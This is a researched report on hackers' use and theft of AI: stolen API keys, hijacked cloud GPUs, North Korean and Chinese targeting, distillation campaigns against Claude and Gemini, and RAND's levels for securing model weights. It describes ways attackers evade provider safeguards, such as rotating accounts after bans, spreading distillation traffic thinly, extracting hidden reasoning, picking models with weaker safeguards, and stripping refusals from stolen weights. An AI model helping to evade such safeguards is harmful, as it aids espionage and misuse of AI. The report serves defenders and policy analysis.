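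Unlike Kimsuky, the hackers still risk exposing their whole intrusion, including the spying they cared about more, if the owner of the computers investigates an unfamiliar machine. Criminals who resell access have less to lose because they can move on to the next victim. Owners who watch only for sudden large bills will therefore catch the criminals more often than the spies.

In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to get into an organisation's cloud account. Mitchell reports that the attacker turned on AI services, set up machines to run models and asked for a larger GPU quota. The quota request gave both the cloud company and the victim a chance to notice the intrusion. Published accounts don't name the attacker.

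A breached cloud account also hides where an attack comes from. In another case, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and agents inside a victim's cloud to steal thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own internet addresses. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the theft to TeamPCP. SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider mention only a financially motivated attacker, so the attack was probably criminal, but the group responsible is uncertain.

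The table sorts the cases by who was responsible.

| What the hackers used | Linked to a state | Criminal | No group identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys for commercial AI services | UNC6201 and UNC5673 (China) | Operation Bizarre Bazaar; the cases Mandiant investigated | Recon; the JetBrains add-ons |
| Models on their own computers | Kimsuky (North Korea) | – | – |
| A victim's computing power | UNC6508 (China, suspected) | The six-hour credential theft | The April 2026 GPU case |

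Criminals may be running their own models even where a dash appears. They are hard to catch because nobody bills them for this use and no provider sees it.

### Where account bans stop working

Google disables hackers' accounts and projects whenever it identifies them, but SecurityWeek expects the hackers to adapt and keep going. Disposable accounts make this easier, since hackers can keep their access if they open accounts faster than the provider closes them. Some malware is also built to survive bans. Google examined a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to work out how to operate the victim's phone, and found that its operators could replace the Gemini key remotely if they lost the old one. Google disabled the assets tied to the malware and did not name a group behind it.

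Stolen keys pose a different problem because the account belongs to a genuine customer. The provider can cancel the key and issue a new one, but only after someone notices that the customer isn't the one using it. Thousands of requests an hour at three in the morning are easy to spot if the company has never run a model at that time, but a thief who uses the key sparingly is harder to detect.

No provider can ban anyone from an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Bans and monitoring still matter for work that needs the strongest models, many of which are available only as a service. Kimsuky's continued use of ChatGPT suggests that such work still exists. But as open-weight models improve, hackers will be able to do more without a commercial provider, and account bans will hinder them less.

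The owners of the computers then have the best chance of noticing. Ticong recommends tracing every unexplained GPU, new server or jump in cost to an approved project and a known person. Machines and scheduled jobs that the intruder has set up keep running even after the owner changes a stolen password. Ticong advises owners to end the intruder's sessions and replace the exposed credentials before removing those machines, and then to check what else the intruder reached.

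This doesn't help against a group that runs models on its own computers, as Kimsuky does. Defenders have to recognise the attacks themselves, and AI has made this harder by removing the clumsy translations and spelling mistakes that once gave the bait away. Genians therefore recommends watching what a file does after somebody opens it, such as starting a hidden program and contacting an outside server every half hour. Genians sells software that does this, but the reasoning is sound, because better-written bait doesn't change what the malware has to do.

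## Is North Korea after AI itself, or after money?

North Korean hackers could have three reasons to attack companies that build AI or AI tools. The companies' computers may hold cryptocurrency, or passwords that lead to it. The hackers may also want to use AI models in their own operations, or to steal AI research. Most of the public evidence points to cryptocurrency. There are hints of the other two motives, but no investigator appears to have published a case in which a North Korean group clearly broke into a company to get access to AI models or steal AI research.

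### What the Mastra malware collected

The June 2026 attack on the Mastra package is a good test of motive because hardly any package would have been a better target for hackers who wanted keys to AI models.

According to Microsoft, the malware searched Chrome, Edge and Brave for 166 browser extensions, which Microsoft describes as cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied the browser history and recorded details such as the computer's name and installed programs. Microsoft's list of what the malware collected does not include AI keys.

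Other accounts of the attack do include AI keys. Security Boulevard's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the security company Mend, describes the malware as harvesting keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but shows no code from the part of the malware that would have done this. It names the same eight credentials as Likhith's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), but Likhith was listing what Mastra users' computers typically hold. Likhith called the theft of such secrets the "most likely outcome" without having seen the malware's main program, because the test had blocked its download. Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* describes the attack only as "likely aiming" for AI keys and cloud credentials. The claim that the malware stole AI keys therefore probably began as a reasonable prediction.

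JFrog, a software security company, examined the main program and found that its first message to the attackers listed the websites the user had visited, the installed and running programs, and any targeted extensions. The code JFrog recovered didn't directly steal passwords or wallet files, but the attackers could have sent further programs later to take AI keys from selected computers. JFrog advises victims to replace all their credentials, including AI keys.

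AI keys are often stored in plain text where any program can read them. The attackers could have collected them in the first message with very little extra work, but they didn't. This is fairly good evidence that AI keys were not their main aim, though they may have preferred to study each computer before taking anything that might raise an alarm.

The list of extensions is also slightly broader than Microsoft's description suggests. OpenSourceMalware's *Mastra Attack Targets Crypto, Password Managers, Authenticators, and Zapier* (2026) identifies 18 that have nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Most are password managers, and one is Zapier, a service that connects a user's accounts on different websites. A similar malware campaign, HyperHives, looked for only seven of the 18. A password manager may hold the login for a cryptocurrency exchange or for an AI company's cloud account. The other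 148 extensions relate to cryptocurrency, which shows that it was the attackers' main interest.

### The case for money

The victims of other attacks support the same conclusion. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), Sapphire Sleet poisoned software for trading on the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX in January 2026, two months before it attacked Axios. In January and February, Famous Chollima targeted cryptocurrency and blockchain companies by sharing software projects that ran malware when somebody opened them in an AI-focused code editor.

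The PromptMink packages and the altered Claude Code settings were also aimed at cryptocurrency, and the Binance thieves used the exchange's internal AI tools to get to its wallets. In each of these cases, the attackers used AI software as a way to reach money held elsewhere.

Money can also explain attacks on software unrelated to cryptocurrency, because the list of extensions would help the hackers find the wallets among thousands of infected computers. Microsoft judges that Sapphire Sleet mainly wants to steal cryptocurrency wallets. It adds that the group also wants technology and intellectual property, but only if related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains.

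The Axios attack fits this explanation less well than the Mastra attack. OpenSourceMalware notes that the Axios malware didn't look for browser extensions, and remote control of a computer is useful for any purpose. The belief that the attackers wanted cryptocurrency is based mostly on the group's past activity.

It is also unclear why the attackers chose Mastra, since plenty of packages have more users. They may have expected people who build AI agents to own more cryptocurrency than most programmers. PromptMink's bait shows that another North Korean group had noticed the overlap between AI developers and cryptocurrency owners. Or Mastra may have been the project where somebody clicked on the link. Groups that approach maintainers through fake calls presumably fail with many of them, and nobody has published a list of the failed attempts.

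### The case for AI access

North Korean groups use AI heavily and can't legally buy it from American companies. CrowdStrike says Famous Chollima made the most advanced use of AI of any attacker it observed, creating fake companies to support its fake workers. If providers closed all the group's accounts, this work would become much slower, but stolen API keys would keep it going. The group has already infected thousands of developers who may have such keys.

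But there are easier ways to get AI access, such as buying an account from a broker or running free models, as Kimsuky does. A stolen key may stop working as soon as its owner sees the bill. It would make little sense to spend weeks deceiving a maintainer just to steal a key.

The detailed cases of AI account theft point to criminals instead. In May 2026 an attacker used a company's cloud account to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. The requests varied so much in length and model that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was passing on requests from paying customers. CrowdStrike attributes the theft to a "likely financially motivated" actor and doesn't connect it to North Korea.

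The desire for AI access may affect what North Korean hackers do with the keys they find, but there is little sign that it decides whom they attack. Even the effect on how they use keys is a guess, because nobody has publicly traced a stolen AI key to a North Korean user.

### The case for AI technology

The idea that North Korea wants AI technology draws on several older thefts. Someone working with the fake-worker scheme took files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and PromptMink's later malware copied whole software projects. TechInformed cites an FBI warning from January 2025 that North Korean IT workers had taken proprietary and sensitive data from company networks.

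North Korea also has groups that mainly conduct espionage. CrowdStrike (2026) names one of them, Labyrinth Chollima, among the North Korean groups that targeted technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report lists Famous Chollima among the state groups that pursue research and intellectual property at academic institutions.

The most important evidence may be the second backdoor that the Mastra attackers installed on machines Microsoft calls "high-value targets". On those machines, the attackers also weakened the antivirus protection and gave themselves access that survived a restart. A person with such access can search for and take anything of interest, including research that the malware isn't programmed to look for. Microsoft doesn't explain what made a target valuable. An engineer at a cryptocurrency exchange and a researcher at an AI lab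 might both have qualified. If Microsoft published who the targets were and which files the attackers opened, that would settle much of the question.

Without that information, the evidence that North Korea is after AI technology is thin. CrowdStrike also calls Famous Chollima's activity in universities opportunistic and not specific to any sector, which weakens the claim about academic research. The FBI warning covers proprietary data of every kind. PromptMink's copied projects came mostly from cryptocurrency developers, which fits a search for money at least as well as a search for AI technology.

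North Korea would also get less out of stolen AI technology than a country that trains its own large models. Unpublished training methods are of limited use without the computing power to apply them. A stolen frontier model would be more useful, especially for hacking, but running it would take expensive machines, and the best open-weight models are free. Kimsuky was still learning to use open-weight models when Genians examined its servers. AI theft is therefore a lower priority for North Korea but not pointless, and the regime could try to sell what it stole.

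The Axios malware ran at OpenAI, and OpenAI found no sign that the attackers went any further. This is only weak evidence that they weren't interested, because the malware ran in an automated task that may have ended before anybody in North Korea noticed whose computer it was. If North Korean hackers ignored a cryptocurrency wallet and copied a lab's training code, that would be far stronger evidence that they were after AI itself than anything published so far.

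### China's 58% and North Korea's 47%

In June 2026, news articles seemed to disagree about which country attacks technology companies most. *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) put China first. A day later, *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) seemed to put North Korea far ahead.

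Both figures come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The report attributes more than 58% of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the sector to groups linked to China, and 47% of all state-sponsored interactive, or hands-on, intrusions to Famous Chollima. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

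According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the 58% figure because the group's many operations would have skewed the results. The remaining intrusions were 58.5% Chinese, 22% North Korean, 14.6% Iranian and 4.9% Russian.

If both figures count the same kind of intrusion, then out of every 100 state-sponsored intrusions, Famous Chollima carried out 47 and everyone else 53. China accounts for 58.5% of those 53, or about 31. Other North Korean groups account for about 12, which brings North Korea's total to about 59.

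| Country | Share without Famous Chollima | Estimated share with it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3% |

The estimate depends on that "if". In its written summaries, CrowdStrike uses "targeted" for the 58% and "interactive" or "hands-on-keyboard" for the 47%, but in its podcast it describes the 58% as a share of interactive intrusions too. The number of cases may also be small. The four percentages in the first column match 24, 9, 6 and 2 cases out of 41, although larger totals would also fit. With 41 cases, one more intrusion would change a country's share by about two percentage points.

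Famous Chollima's 47% is its share of attacks by states only, so Collins's headline is wrong to say "all attacks". CrowdStrike attributes 65% of hands-on operations against technology companies to criminals, which leaves at most 35% for states and about 16% for Famous Chollima.

Two months later, CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report gave a much higher figure. It covers July 2025 to June 2026 and attributes 44% of all intrusions at technology companies to Famous Chollima and 59% to states overall, so the group carried out about three-quarters of the state-sponsored ones. The report also attributes 55% of "all nation-state intrusions" to Famous Chollima. That figure probably covers every industry, since 55% of the 59% would be only 32% of intrusions at technology companies, not 44%.

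The jump from 16% to 44% doesn't mean that the group's activity nearly tripled, because the two periods share nine months and the later report counts automated attacks as well as interactive ones. Criminals' share fell from 65% to 41% between the reports, probably for the same reason.

These percentages don't measure what the attackers wanted. A fake employee who collects a salary and a Chinese group that reads a company's email may each count as one intrusion. CrowdStrike thinks Famous Chollima's main motive is money, and that its fake workers target technology companies because they offer well-paid remote jobs. North Korea's large share of the intrusions is therefore better evidence that it is after money than that it is trying to steal AI.

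### What investigators are likely to miss

According to TechInformed, 45% of the hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike's threat hunters found in the sector were at North American companies. That share probably reflects both where attackers look for targets and where CrowdStrike sells its products. The hunters search the systems of CrowdStrike's customers, so these figures would not include an attack on a small AI developer that uses another security company, or none.

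Theft of money is also much easier to notice than theft of research, because copying a training method leaves the original in place. A company may never discover the theft, and if it does, it may have no reason to tell the public. OpenAI had to ask its Mac users to update their apps after the Axios attack, which would have been difficult without some explanation. A lab that lost only unpublished research would not face that pressure.

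Attribution can add to the bias, because investigators rely partly on the choice of victims, as ReversingLabs did with PromptMink. If a North Korean group used new malware to steal AI research, investigators might well suspect China first. The record would then overstate North Korea's focus on money, partly because investigators treat financial theft as a sign of North Korean involvement.

Security companies also choose what to emphasise. CrowdStrike titled its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but its blog post on the same report says only that such capabilities are "likely a high-value target". A company that sells protection has a reason to prefer the stronger claim, and news coverage tends to follow the press release.

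These biases all make North Korean theft of AI research look rarer than it is, but they probably don't hide a large campaign. The same companies, watching the same customers, do find quiet Chinese espionage at technology firms, including by groups that stay in a network for a long time. If North Korea were stealing AI research on a similar scale, these companies would probably have caught it at least once, though they could easily have missed a handful of thefts.

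## Chinese operations against AI research and AI companies

Chinese hacking groups have shown an interest in AI research that is hard to find in North Korea's record. They have emailed AI experts and spied on research institutions that have no cryptocurrency to steal. Chinese AI companies have been copying the abilities of American models on a huge scale by asking them questions. American officials often describe both the hacking and the copying as Chinese theft of AI, but the evidence of government involvement is much stronger for the hacking.

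### Emails to AI experts

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which Microsoft calls Storm-1982, had sent malware to fewer than ten people. All of them seemed to be connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint didn't name. The sender claimed to have had trouble with an AI tool and asked the recipient to answer some questions or pass them on to technical staff. The attached file installed a program that let the attackers control the computer remotely.

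Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. The short list of recipients supports this, since a group that wanted money would have emailed many more people. The evidence of a link to China was weaker. The malware was a variant of an old tool that Chinese-speaking hackers have often used, but others can get it too. Proofpoint did not tie the emails to any particular government objective with high confidence.

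In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, which it described as a suspected China-based group, had also targeted OpenAI employees. The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI's security systems blocked the messages before they reached the work inboxes. The group also used ChatGPT accounts to research software flaws and get help with scripts.

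These emails were much simpler than the North Korean approaches to software developers. An email filter can inspect an attachment but not a conversation that starts on LinkedIn and moves to a video call.

### Spying on research institutions

UNC6508, which Google suspects of running AI models on its victims' computers, has attacked North American research organisations since 2023. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions.

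Universities publish much of their AI research, but an intruder can read the results months earlier, along with the failed experiments that researchers seldom publish. Medical and military institutions also hold data and projects that they never intend to release. Google's description of the targets is good evidence of what the group wanted, but the published accounts don't list the AI work it took.

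Tech Jack Solutions (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings on technology companies as showing that five China-linked groups sought training data, machine-learning infrastructure and intellectual property. This is a stronger claim than the one in CrowdStrike's own blog post, which calls AI capabilities only a likely target. China accounts for a large share of the intrusions that CrowdStrike counted, but that share covers espionage of every kind, so it doesn't establish whether the groups were targeting AI.

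### Did Google change its mind?

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. In May it called AI a "high-value target", though it still considered frontier models themselves hard to compromise. By September it was warning that attackers, from state spies to extortion gangs, were increasingly seeking proprietary AI research and models.

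The two statements cover different things, so the contrast between them does not necessarily mean that the situation rapidly worsened. The February statement covers frontier models and generative AI products, such as Gemini and Claude. The September warning also covers organisations that only use AI, such as hospitals and armed forces. If a spy stole a hospital's model for reading X-rays, the theft would fall under the September warning but not the February statement.

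Google reported no direct attacks on frontier models for 2025, although UNC6508's campaign was already under way that year. Both statements can be true because breaking into a university to read its AI research doesn't count as a direct attack on a frontier model.

The September warning also covers criminals. In several extortion cases, attackers stole models, prompts and source code from companies in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them. SiliconANGLE reports that one healthcare company lost both drug research and a proprietary model this way. Some of the increase therefore comes from gangs that have learned companies will pay to keep their models private.

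The targeting probably did increase between the two statements, since Google describes it as growing within a single quarter. But Google hasn't published case counts for either period, and its investigators may also have begun looking harder for AI theft, so the two statements don't show that state hackers went from ignoring frontier labs to attacking them in seven months.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

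According to the US Justice Department, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. During this period Ding was also discussing a senior job at a Chinese technology company and starting a company in China.

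In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. The jury rejected the defence's argument that the documents couldn't be secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. Such wide access makes theft by an employee easier.

A conviction for economic espionage in the United States requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls, but not proof that a government recruited the thief. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. The application shows that Ding hoped for government support, but not that the Chinese government ordered the theft.

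Instructions for connecting thousands of AI chips are far more useful to China, which is building large data centres, than they would be to North Korea.

### What distillation copies

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which requires neither a break-in nor a dishonest employee. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at repairing software could collect 100,000 broken programs, ask a stronger model to repair each one, and save the answers. It would then train its own model to give similar answers to the same requests.

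Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing so. The dispute is about companies that break a competitor's terms of use by distilling its model, often through accounts opened under false names.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another model can learn very little from the answer to a hard mathematics problem, which may be a single number, but two pages of working show how to reach it. Anthropic and Google therefore normally show users only a summary of the reasoning, and much of the effort in the campaigns they describe went into obtaining the full version.

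In February, Google described a campaign in which somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose its reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model gains more than the skills covered in the copied exchanges. Better reasoning helps with almost every task, including dangerous ones, and Anthropic found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. A model distilled from Claude doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, so its developer has to add safeguards separately.

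Stolen weights would still be much more useful than a distilled copy in most respects, because they give the thief the whole model, including its hidden reasoning and abilities nobody has thought to ask about. A company that distils a model gets only the behaviour it sampled. It also needs a reasonably good model to start with and the computing power to retrain it, and the result may still be worse than the original.

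Distillation has some practical advantages over stealing weights. The company ends up with an improved version of its own model, which already runs on its own machines. It can also distill again when the American developer releases a better model, whereas stolen weights gradually become out of date. But the American developer can close accounts or change its model's answers during distillation, while it can do nothing about weights once they are stolen.

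### The campaigns that Anthropic counted

OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in February 2026. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The Slop, a small news site, gives Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

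In its September report, Anthropic wrote that it had since disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and it published totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are those totals divided by the number of days, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
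| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total, though some of the increase may be because Anthropic got better at recognising distillation. Not all of the exchanges became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's came from their own customers.

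Anthropic says Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected users of coding tools.

The forwarded requests contained material that the customers would not have wanted an American company to see. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded work for a Chinese police bureau and live credentials for a Russian government database.

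Other companies got Claude's answers less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that ordinary people used to reach Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own service of this kind, which offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's. An engineer who uses a cheap, anonymous intermediary for a coding agent may therefore be both exposing the employer's code and supplying training data to a Chinese AI company.

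Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. It based its February attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. It says it has high confidence in its attributions of the September campaigns. The US government named five of the same seven companies in September, which gives Anthropic's claims some support, although the government may have relied partly on Anthropic's information.

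### What makes distillation harder

Operators often respond to account bans by moving to other accounts. Alibaba got access to Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of removing them one at a time.

The number of requests per account is a useful clue only when a company doesn't spread its requests across enough accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Moonshot's forwarded requests came to about six a day per account. The accounts may also have carried other traffic, but six requests a day looks like ordinary use, such as writing emails with Claude.

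Safeguards can help prevent copying if they make a model's answers less useful. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Stricter safeguards at one lab may therefore lead attackers to target its competitors, which is a good reason for labs to share what they find.

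The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend such sharing in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation published in September 2026. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied material less valuable.

Altered answers could also harm honest customers. A research group that sends Claude 50,000 similar questions may look like a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers had become worse. A customer whose request is refused at least knows that something is wrong. Anthropic's approach of asking suspicious users to verify their identity is slower, but it lets honest users clear up the mistake.

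None of these measures recovers transcripts that somebody has already sold. A developer can only make future transcripts less useful, for example by showing less of the model's reasoning. But users sometimes need that reasoning to check whether an answer is right.

### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They base this largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but it doesn't show how much distillation improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied material, which only the companies could do.

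Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models, and also used Claude to develop its training environments and research new model designs. The second use may matter as much as the first, because an AI company can benefit from a better model's research help without training on its answers.

Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and reached a more moderate conclusion, that distillation from Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role. One of the papers found that Alibaba's Qwen-Max would identify itself as Claude and that DeepSeek-V3 would name OpenAI as its creator. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks, because the web is full of text written by other AI models, and a model can learn to give such answers from that text.

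The agencies' lists of copied models also have problems. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

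These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't undermine the main accusation, for which Anthropic has separate and more detailed evidence.

### Washington's accusations and the replies

The White House made its accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memo by Michael Kratsios, head of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PC Gamer. He argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo came weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions.

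According to Security Management, Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The joint advisory that followed in September named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". This general denial doesn't address the accounts and traffic Anthropic describes.

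DeepSeek's researchers had answered part of the accusation earlier. During peer review of their R1 paper, which Nature published in 2025, they told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. This reply concerns a model from January 2025, so it can't answer Anthropic's account of what DeepSeek did in July 2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes no response from any of the six companies to the September advisory.

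The companies also have a legal argument in their favour. Cheung cites a Chinese legal scholar, Han Shuo, who argues that copyright protects a work's expression and not its function, and that distillation copies what a model does. Han concludes that the American companies' contractual bans are practically unenforceable. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies are also defending lawsuits over training on other people's work. Anthropic says the services behind many of these accounts used false identities and stolen API keys, which neither point excuses.

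### Is it a state operation?

None of this establishes that the Chinese government runs the distillation campaigns. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weak claim, because OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025 and any official who follows the news would know about it. According to CyberScoop, the American view is that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it.

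Some American politicians go further. A congressional committee's report, quoted in Security Management, calls the conduct "state-adjacent, and strategically directed". Anthropic, which has published the most evidence, names companies but doesn't accuse the Chinese government of directing them.

The companies have a commercial reason to use distillation, because copying a competitor's answers is cheaper than producing equally good training data. Google found in February that the attempts to copy Gemini came from private companies and researchers around the world. Fierce competition is enough to explain why Chinese businesses would do the same without a government order.

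The forwarded requests are the best evidence that the government did not direct Moonshot's operation. An intelligence service running it would hardly have let Moonshot send an American company surveillance data from a probable military user or live credentials from major Chinese firms. Officials may have encouraged Moonshot to collect Claude's answers without knowing that it was also forwarding customers' requests, but they can't have been supervising the work very closely.

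On the other side, Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways of answering politically sensitive questions, which suggests that DeepSeek was preparing its models to satisfy Chinese censors. But any company selling a chatbot in China has to do this, so the requests are evidence of regulation more than of an order to distil American models.

Members of a Chinese military unit have also distilled an American model, though on the scale of a research project. Cheung describes a paper in which they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code.

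Other examples in Cheung's review need more caution because several footnotes appear to be attached to the wrong claims. Cheung also cites a paper on planting hidden faults in jointly trained models as evidence of efforts to conceal copying, but the paper's title describes a different kind of attack.

UNC6508 is probably a state actor under Microsoft's definition, which covers people who hack for a state or at its direction. The published evidence doesn't show that the distillation campaigns meet this definition. Evidence of an instruction from a ministry, or of a contract that paid for the copied answers, would change that, and American intelligence agencies may have similar evidence they haven't published.

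The Chinese government could still benefit without directing anything. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models. If it does the same with models trained on Claude's answers, the Chinese military can download them, as can anyone else with suitable computers, including the North Korean group Kimsuky.

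## What it would take to keep model weights from a state

The weights of the strongest American models, unlike those of many Qwen models, are secret, so a government that wanted them would have to steal them.

### Why a lab can't undo the theft

After the Axios attack, OpenAI replaced its signing certificate. A company can do the same with a stolen password or API key, which makes the thief's copy useless. A lab can't disable stolen weights this way. It can train a better model, but the stolen one keeps working as long as the thief has computers to run it on.

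A state needs to steal only one copy of a model's weights, and running the model costs very little compared with training it. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. At that price, $1 million pays for about 150 billion words of output.

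Someone who steals the weights can also get rid of the safeguards, because the lab's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights and further training can remove the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because the file is very large, often several terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read it. Even researchers who use the model all day mostly need its outputs. A model's design, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND gives this as one reason for concentrating on weights.

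### No publicly confirmed theft

As of 5 December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier lab's weights. According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, but nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes Chinese distillation campaigns, but these collected models' answers rather than their weights.

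Outsiders have got into frontier labs in other ways. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology, and a group that reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the lab can cut off access.

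The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights would have strong reason to use them quietly, and the lab might never find out.

The distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence that China has not stolen Claude's weights. Alibaba would have had little reason to query Claude on such a scale if it already had them. But a Chinese intelligence service could have stolen the weights without giving them to Alibaba.

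### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses terms from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including intelligence and security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted hacking operations into five classes by the resources behind them and defined a security level for each.

| Level | What it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
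|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everybody at once | Login with a second factor, records of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of security |
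| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection while the weights are in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, eight layers |

The defenses are layered because an attacker at the higher levels will probably get past some of them. RAND assumes that leading states hold large numbers of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so a lab can't rely on any single program being secure.

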